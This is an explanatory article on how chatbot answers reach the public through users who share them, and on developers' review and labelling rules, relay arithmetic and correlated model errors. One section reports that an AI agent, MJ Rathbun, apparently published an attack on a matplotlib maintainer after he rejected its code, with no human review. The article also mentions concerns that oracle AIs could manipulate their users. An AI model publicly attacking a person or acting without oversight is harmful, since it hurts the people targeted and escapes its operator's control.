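# Mass relaying of chatbot output by private users, and how it reaches the public

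## From a private answer to a public audience

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. When a user writes a question, the developer's servers run a language model (software that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it), and the reply appears on the user's screen, where at first only the user can see it. Many replies are never shared, but others appear in social media posts, news articles, software projects and search results because the user copied them, took a picture of them or made a link to them.

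Developers and safety researchers have long considered it a safeguard that a chatbot's text reaches the public only if a person passes it on. The number of people who can do this is now very large. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) puts ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at more than 1.2 billion weekly users. It is an open question whether the safeguard limits how much chatbot text society as a whole sees, or only how much each user spreads.

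### Answering and publishing

AI agents lack this safeguard, even though an agent can run on the same model as a chatbot. The difference is in the software around the model. A chatbot program displays the model's text and stops, whereas an agent program looks for commands in the text, such as opening a web page, running code or sending a message. It carries them out, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. An email that the model writes in a chatbot is only a draft on the screen, but an agent may already have sent it.

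In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python library matplotlib, turned down a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, and an attack on him then appeared on the account's blog. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), by Shambaugh, reprints a statement from the anonymous operator who set up MJ Rathbun as an agent. The operator says they told the agent to blog frequently and deal with comments by itself ("you respond, dont ask me"), and that they did not read the attack before it went online. Nobody can verify this statement, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cautioned early on that outsiders could not tell an autonomous agent from a human pretending to be one. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed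 or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent.

If the 75% figure is right, the public read the post before any responsible person did. A chatbot could not have put the post online, even if it wrote all of it.

Many newer products fall in the middle. OpenAI's personal agents, which it calls dots, work around the clock in a user's email, calendar and other apps. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a dot that found a tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved. When a dot looks for useful information without a request, OpenAI restricts it to reading and taking private notes, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*; its research tools cannot message other people. On assigned work, a dot has its own browser and computer, and the user can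 write rules about which actions need approval, so whether a person reviews its output before it reaches others depends partly on the user's settings.

But dots come only with paid plans. Mediasat puts the number of paying ChatGPT users at a little over 100 million, which leaves roughly 1.1 billion weekly users without one. For them, the chatbot still normally gives an answer and the person decides what to do with it.

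### Why a person in between looked like enough

The thinking behind that arrangement predates the products. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined "Oracle AI", a system that does nothing except answer questions. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) summarises their conclusion that oracles may be safer than unrestricted AI but remain dangerous. It also notes that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper on machine-learning accidents, described systems that only speak or recommend as having relatively little potential for harm. The reason, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) states, is that an oracle can influence the world only through its user.

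These writers worried that a superintelligent oracle might manipulate the person asking it questions. Researchers therefore proposed confining it to yes-or-no answers, or resetting it after each question so that it could not manipulate someone over time. Both remedies act within a single conversation and have little to do with where the answer goes afterwards.

Companies adopted a more modest version of the idea. When OpenAI (2020) first offered outside developers access to its models, it listed keeping "a human in the loop" among the constraints that can make text generation safer. It regarded the "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text" as especially open to misuse. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Safety best practices*, also recommends that a person review outputs before use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that produce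 text or images for people to review from agents, whose failures can do damage before anyone can step in. Yoshua Bengio, one of that report's chairs, said at the India AI Impact Summit that with chatbots "the human is in the loop", whereas an agent may work alone for hours or days, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* reports.

Such comparisons call for caution because agents differ from chatbots in more than the lack of a human reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying model does as a chatbot. So if agents turn out to cause more harm, the lack of human review would not explain all of the difference.

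The strongest argument for human review starts with the user, who reads each piece of chatbot text before the public can. The user asked the question, knows what the answer is for, and may well spot an error or a cruelty that an automatic filter would miss. Users also have something to lose, since they post under their own names or accounts, and OpenAI's *Usage Policies* warn that the company holds people accountable for inappropriate use. Reviewing capacity grows with use because every new user is also a new reviewer, whereas a company has to hire moderators. Copying and posting also take effort, which slows publication in a way that an agent's publishing tools do not. If all of that holds, users stop harmful text before it is posted, and output reaches the public only when someone chooses to post it.

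This argument has merit, because a person who recognises a false answer and closes the window keeps it from spreading without any action by the developer. But the argument considers only one user at a time.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so even a tiny share of what they receive would be a great deal of text. These users also decide separately what to post. If a chatbot gives much the same false answer to ten thousand people, and only one of them believes it and posts it, the answer becomes public even though human review succeeded 9,999 times. A newspaper editor who rejects a bad article keeps it from all of the paper's readers, but a chatbot user who decides not to post an answer has no influence over the next user who gets the same one.

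The worry also applies to machines that are neither manipulative nor superhuman. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, points out that a system that only answers questions still affects the world, because its users act on the answers. For example, a published forecast can change the chances of the event it forecasts. Passing an answer on to others is one of the easiest ways for a user to act on it.

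### Relays and exposure

A relay occurs when a person copies, links to or posts chatbot output where people outside the conversation can see it. Human mediation means that a model's text reaches others only if a person chooses to pass it on. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, MJ Rathbun did not work under human mediation, according to its operator.

Exposure means one person seeing one piece of chatbot output, and total exposure is the sum over all people and all pieces. If a user reads an answer and then posts it where 500 others see it, the total is 501. If the same 500 people see a second answer, they add another 500. Human mediation can affect only the exposures beyond the user's own, since the user reads the answer either way. Exposure measures viewings rather than damage, so a good recipe and a libel seen by equal numbers of people count the same.

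Text gets out of a private conversation by four main routes:

- Share links, which are web addresses that a chatbot's share button creates and that show a copy of a conversation to anyone who has them. Claude, the chatbot of the developer Anthropic, offers public links for documents as well, and one such document, *ChatGPT's user base nears one billion weekly and counting*, comes up in web searches under the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified."
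- Screenshots and transcripts. In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose published a long exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him, and Microsoft then capped the length of conversations, a step that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats as an implicit admission that long chats made the system less reliable.
- Posts from human-run accounts, meaning accounts whose posts a person makes, whoever or whatever wrote the text. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that matplotlib's volunteers face a flood of AI-generated code, some of which people copy across themselves while agents submit the rest.
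- AI content farms, websites that publish large amounts of generated text with little or no review, usually for advertising revenue. Mewayz's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a page about Shambaugh's case, shows what publishing without review looks like, with raw formatting codes on display and a filler sentence where a summary should be, though it does not disclose how anyone produced it.

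The case for human mediation depends less on the route than on the state of mind of the person using it. Some people relay output deliberately. They have read the text, know roughly what it is and want others to see it, so they do review it. Whether their review protects anyone depends on what they want, because someone who sets out to mislead will pick a text for being misleading.

In other relays, the person means to publish the text but carelessly fails to check it. Shambaugh's story produced an example within days. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the agent's attack on him, then withdrew its article because it contained quotations that an AI had fabricated, as 404 Media reported. Shambaugh, whom the article misquoted, attributes the error to the site's senior AI reporter. One message to Shambaugh would have exposed the quotations as false. This single case doesn't show how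 often such errors happen, but it does show that even a professional whose job includes checking, writing about the dangers of unsupervised AI text, can publish a model's output without performing the check that the argument relies on.

Some people relay chatbot output without realising that it is going public. In June 2025, users of Meta's AI app posted conversations, audio clips and images to a public feed, seemingly by accident, according to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*. The same article describes shared Claude files that Google's search engine had listed, including business plans and documents on how to run a clinical trial. Most of the people who made those links probably meant them for a colleague or a friend. Anthropic says that a shared page becomes searchable only after someone has posted the link where a search engine can find it, so a human choice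 still came first. This is partly fair, but someone who chooses to send a link to a colleague has not necessarily chosen to show the page to strangers, and the claim that nothing reaches the public unless someone chose it holds only if both count as the same choice.

### AI-text detectors

Relays are hard to count because text copied from a chatbot usually looks like any other text, and people do not reliably mention where they got it. Researchers therefore estimate how much machine-written text is in circulation using AI-text detectors, programs that judge from the wording alone whether a machine is likely to have written a text.

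Developers train a detector to pick up statistical differences between human and machine writing, and it then scores new texts by which kind they resemble more. Some signs of machine writing are familiar, such as frequent use of dashes or the word "delve", but many people write that way too. Such detectors also use subtler patterns in word choice and sentence structure. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on almost half a million English-language web pages.

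Detectors sometimes label human text as machine-written (a false positive) or let machine-written text pass as human (a false negative). Bestvater and colleagues acknowledge both errors, and their data give a rough idea of the false positives. In their samples from 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the detector flagged about 1% of pages on .com addresses. Earlier text generators may have written a few of those pages, but people must have written nearly all of them.

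Wrongly flagging even 1% of human texts can badly distort an estimate of how much text is machine-written when such text is rare. An imaginary detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and misses 10% of machine-written ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 pages are machine-written, it catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human pages. The total of 990 is very close to the truth because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If only 100 of the 10,000 pages are machine-written, the same detector catches 90 and wrongly flags 99. Its estimate of 189 is nearly double the true figure, and humans wrote more than half of the flagged pages.

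Detector figures are therefore more trustworthy for large collections than for single texts. They are also more trustworthy when the reported share is well above the false-positive rate. Detector scores support an estimate for half a million pages much better than they support an accusation against one student or journalist.

Even a perfect detector would leave much of the question about human mediation unanswered, because it analyzes only the text. It cannot show whether a person or an agent acting by itself posted that text. A page that a doctor has checked line by line, leaving most of the chatbot's phrasing in place, may get the same score as a page that nobody read before it went up.

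## Developers' rules requiring a person to review and post

OpenAI first required human mediation in its rules for other companies' products. In June 2020 it opened its GPT-3 models to outside developers through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send text to a model on another company's servers and get text back. Developers could experiment in a private beta, but they could release an application to the public only after it had passed what OpenAI called a "mandatory production review process". Reviewers asked how open-ended and how risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

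OpenAI's list of safer designs included a human in the loop, restrictions on who could use an application, limits on input and output length, content filters and active monitoring. Length limits and access restrictions, unlike a human reader, reduce how much text is generated. OpenAI could also cut off an application that had too few guardrails against misuse, so a developer had a reason to care what all its users did.

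On 26 February 2021, OpenAI clarified "the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators", programs that write social media posts on demand, according to the changelog of its usage policies. It ruled out the whole category, including the simplest generators, whose output passes through a person before it is posted. Developers in an undated thread on the company's forum, *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, took the rule to cover any text ready to paste into social media. They thought a writing aid would be acceptable because its user had to supply the raw material. Their reading was unofficial, but it fits a concern about quantity, because having to write something first limits how many posts a person can produce.

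### From approving products to monitoring users

Over the next two years OpenAI dismantled this system. In January 2022 it simplified its guidelines for copywriting and article-writing tools. Developers who filled in its *Pre-Launch Review Request*, a form since retired, typically heard within two business days whether OpenAI approved, wanted more information or refused. From 25 October 2022, developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for an answer, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI would instead look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, which let anyone with an account ask it to write a tweet.

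OpenAI credited "progress with safeguards" when it removed the waitlist for GPT-3. Looking back on the API's first two years, it also wrote that misuse often took other forms than the ones it had feared most, which weakens the case for vetting applications for expected misuse. But refusing a tweet generator kept all of its would-be users from producing posts with it, while monitoring finds users one at a time, usually after they already have the text.

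Since October 2025 a single policy has covered all of OpenAI's products, so the same list of banned uses applies to private users and companies. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the latest revision, which took effect on 20 November 2026 and covers training rival models, protecting minors, high-stakes uses, national security and intermediaries that resell access to models. Those intermediaries now need prior approval from OpenAI. An application does not need approval merely because it runs on OpenAI's models, even if it produces only social media posts.

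### Reviewing, signing and labelling

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, an undated page that still refers to GPT-3, covers what users themselves may do with output. They may post it on social media if they review each piece by hand, attribute it to their own name or company, and mark it as AI-generated "in a way no user could reasonably miss or misunderstand". Writers of books and stories must explain, in a foreword or somewhere similar, who did the drafting and editing, and a human must take ultimate responsibility for what they publish.

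A user who meets these conditions has read the text, and the audience knows that a machine produced it and who is responsible for it. The policy gives much less guidance on what the review should achieve. Users must not share anything that breaks OpenAI's content rules or may offend others, but no condition requires them to check facts. In OpenAI's sample statement for authors, the author declares having revised the text "to their own liking", which may or may not have included checking facts.

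OpenAI wrote the page for people using its API and reminds them that they are dealing with an unfiltered model. The page also binds ChatGPT users, at least outside Europe, because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require them to follow it. The terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy before sharing it, but call for human review only "as appropriate", a looser standard than reviewing every piece. It may therefore be unclear which standard applies to a joke sent to a group chat.

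### The rules in late 2026

Other developers also divide their rules between a contract and a list of banned uses. Anthropic has its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and its *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Google's main list is its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* apply to developers who build on Gemini models. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, changed its name in July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). It now trades as SpaceXSI, and its rules are in its *Terms of Service* (2026) and *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

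| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sharing | Required, "including using human review as appropriate" | Required for high-risk advice; otherwise users should not rely on output "without independently confirming" it | No general rule; API developers should "use discretion before relying on generated content" | Required, "including using human review and supervision" |
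| Telling readers that AI was involved | Required for posts and publications | Required for high-risk advice and decisions | No general rule | Users may have to apply a disclosure; bans "not being transparent regarding your use of AI" |
| Spam | Banned, with "deceit, fraud, scams" and impersonation | Bans "the generation or distribution of spam" | Bans content that facilitates "spam, phishing, or malware" | Bans "scamming, or spamming" |
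| Passing output off as human | Users may not "represent that Output was human-generated when it was not" | Bans fake personas that "mislead audiences about its origin" | Bans "claiming it was created solely by a human, in order to deceive" | No separate clause; the transparency rule applies |

A rule to review output before sharing it works only if users can recognise what is wrong with a text and take the time to look. OpenAI and SpaceXSI apply this rule to everyone. Anthropic's business customers have a similar duty, at least according to a 2025 copy of its terms from the reseller Carahsoft. In 2023 Google told users of its generative AI services to use discretion before "relying on, publishing, or otherwise using" the output. Its current advice to API developers still covers relying on output but does not mention publishing it.

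Anthropic's rule is the strictest, but it covers only certain advice and decisions. If Claude recommends a change to someone's medication, a qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. General information is exempt. The rule depends on the stakes for each recipient, not the size of the audience, so a user who passes on a recommended dose to one acquaintance needs a qualified reviewer, but a user who posts Claude's general explanation of the same drug to 100,000 followers does not.

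Any review rule is hard to enforce because a developer cannot see whether a user read an answer before posting it. The developer can see only that its model gave the answer, and perhaps that the user pressed a copy button. A false statement in the post does not prove that the user skipped the review, since a careful reader can miss an error. In practice, the rule depends on users checking answers without supervision.

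Disclosure rules depend on the label staying with the text. They bind the user who accepted the terms, but not a stranger who crops the label out of a screenshot and posts the rest. A label also doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed the text. ConductAtlas, for example, publishes its summary of Anthropic's policy under the notice "Generated by a model from the captured document; not read by a person".

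To enforce a labelling rule, a developer would have to find the unlabelled post, show that its own model wrote the text and connect the text to an account. SpaceXSI could shorten this process because its terms allow it to attach disclosures itself and its policy forbids users from removing watermarks (hidden signals that mark output as machine-made). Those terms do not cover Grok on X, a social network where users already have an audience and X's own terms apply.

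Bans on spam are probably the easiest of these rules for developers to enforce, since bulk production often shows in the conversation. A request for 300 product reviews in different voices looks suspicious before anyone has posted one. The bans rest on the assumption that the trouble comes from individual heavy senders. None of the clauses sets a number of posts at which sharing becomes spam, and if ten thousand people each post one similar answer, none of them is a spammer in the ordinary sense.

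Whether a user breaks a ban on passing output off as human depends on what they claim and, under Google's AI policy, also on why they claim it. Someone who posts a chatbot's essay under their own name without mentioning AI has made no explicit claim, and it is arguable whether silence counts as one. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) seem to be broader than its AI policy. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Conduct and Abuse Policy*, they prohibit misrepresenting AI-generated content as human-created, with no mention of intent. Under OpenAI's labelling rule as written, posting the essay without mentioning AI is a breach even if silence doesn't count as a claim.

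Anthropic has moved in the other direction. In April 2026 its policy still banned "presenting results as human-generated" (ConductAtlas, 2026). The November version drops that wording and focuses on fake personas, fake accounts and networks of outlets that hide a common source, though it also bans submitting AI-assisted work without proper attribution. The new wording may be easier to enforce, because a network of fake accounts leaves more evidence than one person who doesn't say how they wrote a post, but it also makes an ordinary user's duty less clear.

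### What the developer can see

Most of these rules concern what happens to text after the developer can no longer see it. The developer has the conversation and knows whose account it came from, but the post usually appears on someone else's platform. OpenAI recommends that companies building on its models attach an identifier to each end user, so that they can trace abuse to one person. However, the identifier only links that person to a request, not to any post made from the output.

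Google's account of its own enforcement has the same limits. The help page to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives five examples of misuse. Three are attempts to generate forbidden content, and one is an attack on Google's security. Only the remaining one, using generated content for fraud, concerns what people do with output.

Developers can sometimes learn how users share output. A developer hosts the pages behind its own share links, so it can know when a user creates one. People who see a harmful post can report it, and some users reveal their plans in the request itself. Outsiders can't easily tell how often any of this leads to action. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that only three of the ten leading developers studied in 2023 disclosed how they enforced their policies.

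Better enforcement would still not limit the total number of posts. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users reviewed, signed and labelled one post a week, they would publish a billion posts a week without breaking the rules on sharing. OpenAI and SpaceXSI warn in their terms that different users may receive similar output, but only to settle who owns it. The rules on sharing do not require developers to find out how many users have posted much the same answer.

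Defenders of such terms can fairly reply that contracts with individuals could never cap the total output reaching the public, and that the terms are useful in other ways, such as giving the company grounds to remove people. All four developers reserve the right to restrict or close accounts, and Anthropic has also listed warnings as an option since November. If a few heavy posters account for much of what reaches the public, banning them could noticeably lower total exposure, although a banned user can move to another company's chatbot.

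Terms also settle who is responsible, at least between the company and its user. Google says a developer who uses Gemini's API is responsible for both their own use of the output and "the use of that content by anyone you share it with". Under the consumer terms of Anthropic and SpaceXSI, users also agree to cover the company's losses from claims arising from their use of the service, as far as the law allows. Such terms give users who read them a strong motive to check output before posting it. They also reduce the company's incentive to count how many people received the same false answer, which only the company can see.

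## How small relay rates add up to large audiences

Developers' rules deal with one user and one post at a time. How much chatbot text the public sees altogether depends on the product of four numbers:

Total exposure through relays = users × outputs per user × relay rate × average audience per relay

The relay rate is the share of chatbot outputs that users pass on to others. The formula covers only what other people see, not what the users themselves read.

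Suppose, for illustration, that a billion people each receive 10 chatbot outputs a week and post 1 in every 1,000 of them. The average user would post an output only about once every two years, but together users would make 10 million posts a week. If 50 people saw each one, those posts would get 500 million views.

If 2% of the text users would like to post is faulty, for example because it contains a false claim about a medicine, then without any review 200,000 faulty posts would go out each week and get 10 million views. If users read the text first and catch 90% of the faulty pieces, 20,000 faulty posts would still go out each week and get 1 million views, even though each user would let one through only about once in 960 years on average. Real users may catch far fewer faulty pieces.

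In this example, review cuts the number of faulty posts by 90%, whatever the starting number. It therefore doesn't limit the total, and a tenfold growth in use cancels its effect. Smaller increases in several factors can combine to produce that growth. If the number of users, outputs per user, the relay rate and the average audience each rise by 78%, views of faulty posts rise tenfold, back to 10 million a week.

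Cutting a harm by nine tenths is still a large benefit, and that fraction may not fall much as use grows, because the number of reviewers grows too. Readers' time also limits total views. If people spend no more time reading than before, additional posts will have smaller audiences or take readers from other writing.

### The chance that somebody posts it

For some outputs, the number of posts matters less than whether anyone posts them at all. A chatbot might, for example, give the same false accusation to everyone who asks about a certain person. Let p be the chance that one recipient relays the output, and n the number of recipients. Each recipient keeps it private with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that every one of them keeps it private is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one person relays it is:

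1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 1 million, an average of 100 people would post the accusation, and the chance that nobody posts it is about 4 × 10^−44, which is effectively zero. The table gives the results for smaller groups and for review that stops nine in ten relays.

| Recipients | Average number of relays without review | Chance of at least one relay without review | Chance of at least one relay if review stops 90% |
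|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% | 99.995% |

Review that stops 90% of relays gives the same protection as cutting the number of recipients by 90%. With a million recipients, review would have to stop 99.99% of relays to keep the chance of publication at 1%.

The calculation uses the same p for every output, which is unrealistic because some errors are much easier to recognise than others. Suppose 100 different errors each reach a million people. Ninety-nine are so obvious that nobody posts them, but 1 recipient in 100 posts the last because it is plausible. The average relay rate is again 1 in 10,000 and the total is again 10,000 posts, but only one error reaches the public. If every error had the average relay rate, all 100 would. Review by users can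 therefore keep many errors entirely private if almost everyone recognises them, but it does much less against errors that fool people.

### Onward sharing and uneven audiences

People who see a post may pass it on too. Mathematicians model such chains as a branching process, in which each event sets off a random number of further events of the same kind. How far a chain spreads depends mainly on R, the average number of new relays each relay causes.

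R is the average number of relays that each post or relay leads to directly. If R is 0.5, an original post leads on average to half a relay, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Counting the original, the average chain has 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) posts, which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. As long as R stays below 1, every chain dies out.

When R, the average number of further relays each relay causes, is above 1, a chain can keep growing until it runs short of people who have not seen the post, but many chains still die out. Suppose each relay has a 60% chance of causing two more and a 40% chance of causing none, so that R is 1.2. A chain dies out if it stops at once, or if it splits in two and both branches die out. The probability of dying out, d, is therefore given by d = 0.4 + 0.6d². The solution that applies here is d = 2/3, so two thirds of chains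 die out and one third keep growing.

Human judgment can reduce the total number of relays more than proportionally. If people along the chain become half as likely to share the post, R falls from 1.2 to 0.6, no chain takes off, and the average chain has only 2.5 relays. This is a good argument for human mediation, but the reduction depends on people who never saw the original conversation and may not know that a machine wrote the text. The chatbot's user controls only whether the chain starts. Careful users start fewer chains with faulty text, but each chain they do start is as likely to take off as before.

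A chain that spreads widely can collect more views than thousands of ordinary posts, so an average audience can be misleading. In the illustrative week, 1,000 of the 10 million posts might get 400,000 views each while the rest get about 10. The average is still 50, but those 1,000 posts account for 80% of all views. On average, two of the 20,000 faulty posts would be among them. In about one week in seven, none would be, and the faulty posts would get about 200,000 views in total. That total would pass 2 million in about one week in 19, when five or more faulty posts were widely seen.

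Views of faulty posts depend far more on the people whose posts are widely seen than on everyone else. If those people caught every error before posting, views of faulty posts would fall by 80%, even if nobody else became more careful. But widely seen posts could also be faulty more often than others, since a false claim may spread widely because it is surprising.

Relay rates probably vary as much as audiences do. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a detector on comments posted in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They counted only longer comments that the detector rated as almost certainly machine-written, so they probably missed many. Such comments were rare overall but reached 9% in some communities in some months, and a small fraction of users often posted most of them. These comments earned about as many net upvotes as human ones. A count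 of published pages, however, can exaggerate the audience. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, trace about four fifths of the growth in AI text on the web to the least-connected sites, which probably have few readers.

### Many reviewers, similar answers

If a million people put the same question to a million friends, they will hear many different mistakes, but if they all ask one chatbot, many of them may get the same one. The at-least-one calculation then applies with a very large n, and it may also apply across companies if their chatbots give similar answers.

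Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how similar chatbots' answers are when a request has no single right answer. They selected 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, with settings that allow considerable randomness. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with similar meanings get a score close to 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the model Qwen produced the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

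These scores are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, partly because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that pairs of answers to one request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

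Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them included a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so this could reflect how humans write. The researchers tried to gather human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Rewording the request, for instance by addressing the model as a poet who avoids clichés, made the answers more varied, so users who each phrase a question in their own way may get less similar answers than the experiments suggest.

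*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with answers from people, across 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Only about three people answered each prompt, but answers from the same model were more alike than answers from different people in every language and for every model. Switching to another chatbot restores some variety, though apparently less than asking another person would.

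Chatbots' similar mistakes matter more than their similar metaphors, which do little harm. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also made similar errors when forecasting the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together.

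Neither result proves that the models share a peculiar defect, because some wrong options tempt people too, and a surprising election result makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), whether models agree "too much" depends on the analyst's choices, including which models and questions to compare. But for a user deciding whether to post an answer, the agreement matters more than its cause. If a second chatbot repeats the first one's mistake, asking it makes the user more confident without catching the mistake.

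Correlation between errors does not change the average number of faulty posts, but it makes more of them repeat the same error. If 20,000 posts all repeat one error, it can look as though 20,000 people had independently found it to be true, whereas readers would rarely see the same error twice if every post contained a different one. However, the developer may be able to correct a shared error for everyone at once.

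### The same answer in private

Most users who receive a false answer never post it, but they have still read it, and review before posting cannot reduce this private exposure. In the illustrative week, users themselves read 10 billion outputs, 20 times the 500 million views that come from relays. If 2% of all outputs are faulty, users read 200 million faulty outputs in private, compared with 1 million views of faulty posts.

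Private answers can affect the wider world without anyone publishing them, as happened at Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of printed music into notation that users can play back. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the site's error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters, which Soundslice had never supported. He was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it.

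The company considered putting up disclaimers but decided to build the feature. PC Gamer, citing 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, reports about 5 to 10 images a day for a month or two. That is roughly 150 to 600 uploads, although more people may have received the advice and ignored it. The screenshots showed ChatGPT's text to someone outside the conversations, but only to one developer reading error logs, not to the general public.

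Each of those users knew only that an upload had failed. Holovaty could see the pattern because all the failed uploads ended up in one place. He was glad to add a useful tool but wondered whether companies should build features in response to misinformation. The false answer did little damage in this case. If a chatbot gave thousands of people the same wrong advice about a medicine, each doctor might see only one of them and never notice the common cause.

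The developer can deal with such errors before anyone reads them by changing how the model answers. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic reasons that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices", because many people with different intentions message it. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them. Most people who ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can tell them what not to mix.

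Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some requests even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others. If a million people send such a request, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is 63%. This reasoning is mainly about users' intentions, but Anthropic also warns that Claude's errors can be duplicated across conversations, and that Claude nudging people towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

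### Three aims for human mediation

Human mediation can keep some outputs from the public entirely. It works well for answers that only a few people receive, such as advice about one user's quarrel with a neighbour. It also works for errors that almost everyone recognises. It fails for a plausible false answer to a popular question, because a single post makes the answer public. If such an answer must never get out, the developer has to prevent the model from giving it.

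A more modest aim is to reduce how much faulty text reaches the public. Review by users does this, and could do it by a large amount, but as use grows, the total stays level only if the review or the answers improve. If the number of users doubles, the number of faulty posts stays the same only if users catch 95% of the faulty text instead of 90%, or if the faulty share of the text falls from 2% to 1%. Better answers would also halve the share of faulty text that users read in private, whereas catching more of it before posting helps only the public.

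Human mediation can also keep the model from choosing what becomes public and when, regardless of how many posts users make or whether they check them. A chatbot has to wait for someone to ask, and it cannot choose which user will post the answer, where, or on what day. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, could put an attack on Scott Shambaugh online without waiting for anyone, if its operator's account is true.

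If a chatbot's answers to a popular question all lean the same way, some of its users will almost certainly post them, even though nobody can predict which ones. If a million people received these answers, spread evenly over a week, and 1 in 10,000 posted theirs, the first post would appear after an hour and 40 minutes on average.

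## How carefully people check chatbot text before passing it on

How well human mediation protects the public depends on how much faulty text users catch before they post it. This is hard to measure because a user can check an answer in another browser tab, ask a friend or think about it, and none of that appears in the conversation. Researchers have more often studied observable behavior, such as what users write back to a chatbot and how much of its text they change.

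### Replies to chatbot answers

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 cases in which a chatbot gave an answer and the user replied. The cases come from two collections of real conversations. ShareChat holds conversations with several chatbots that users had made public, and WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute. A language model sorted the users' replies into four groups:

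- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- Checking: the user asks for evidence or confirmation, for example "What is your source?"
- Challenging: the user says that the answer is wrong or proposes a correction, whether or not the user is right.
- Not qualifying: the answer contains nothing to check, or the reply does not engage with it.

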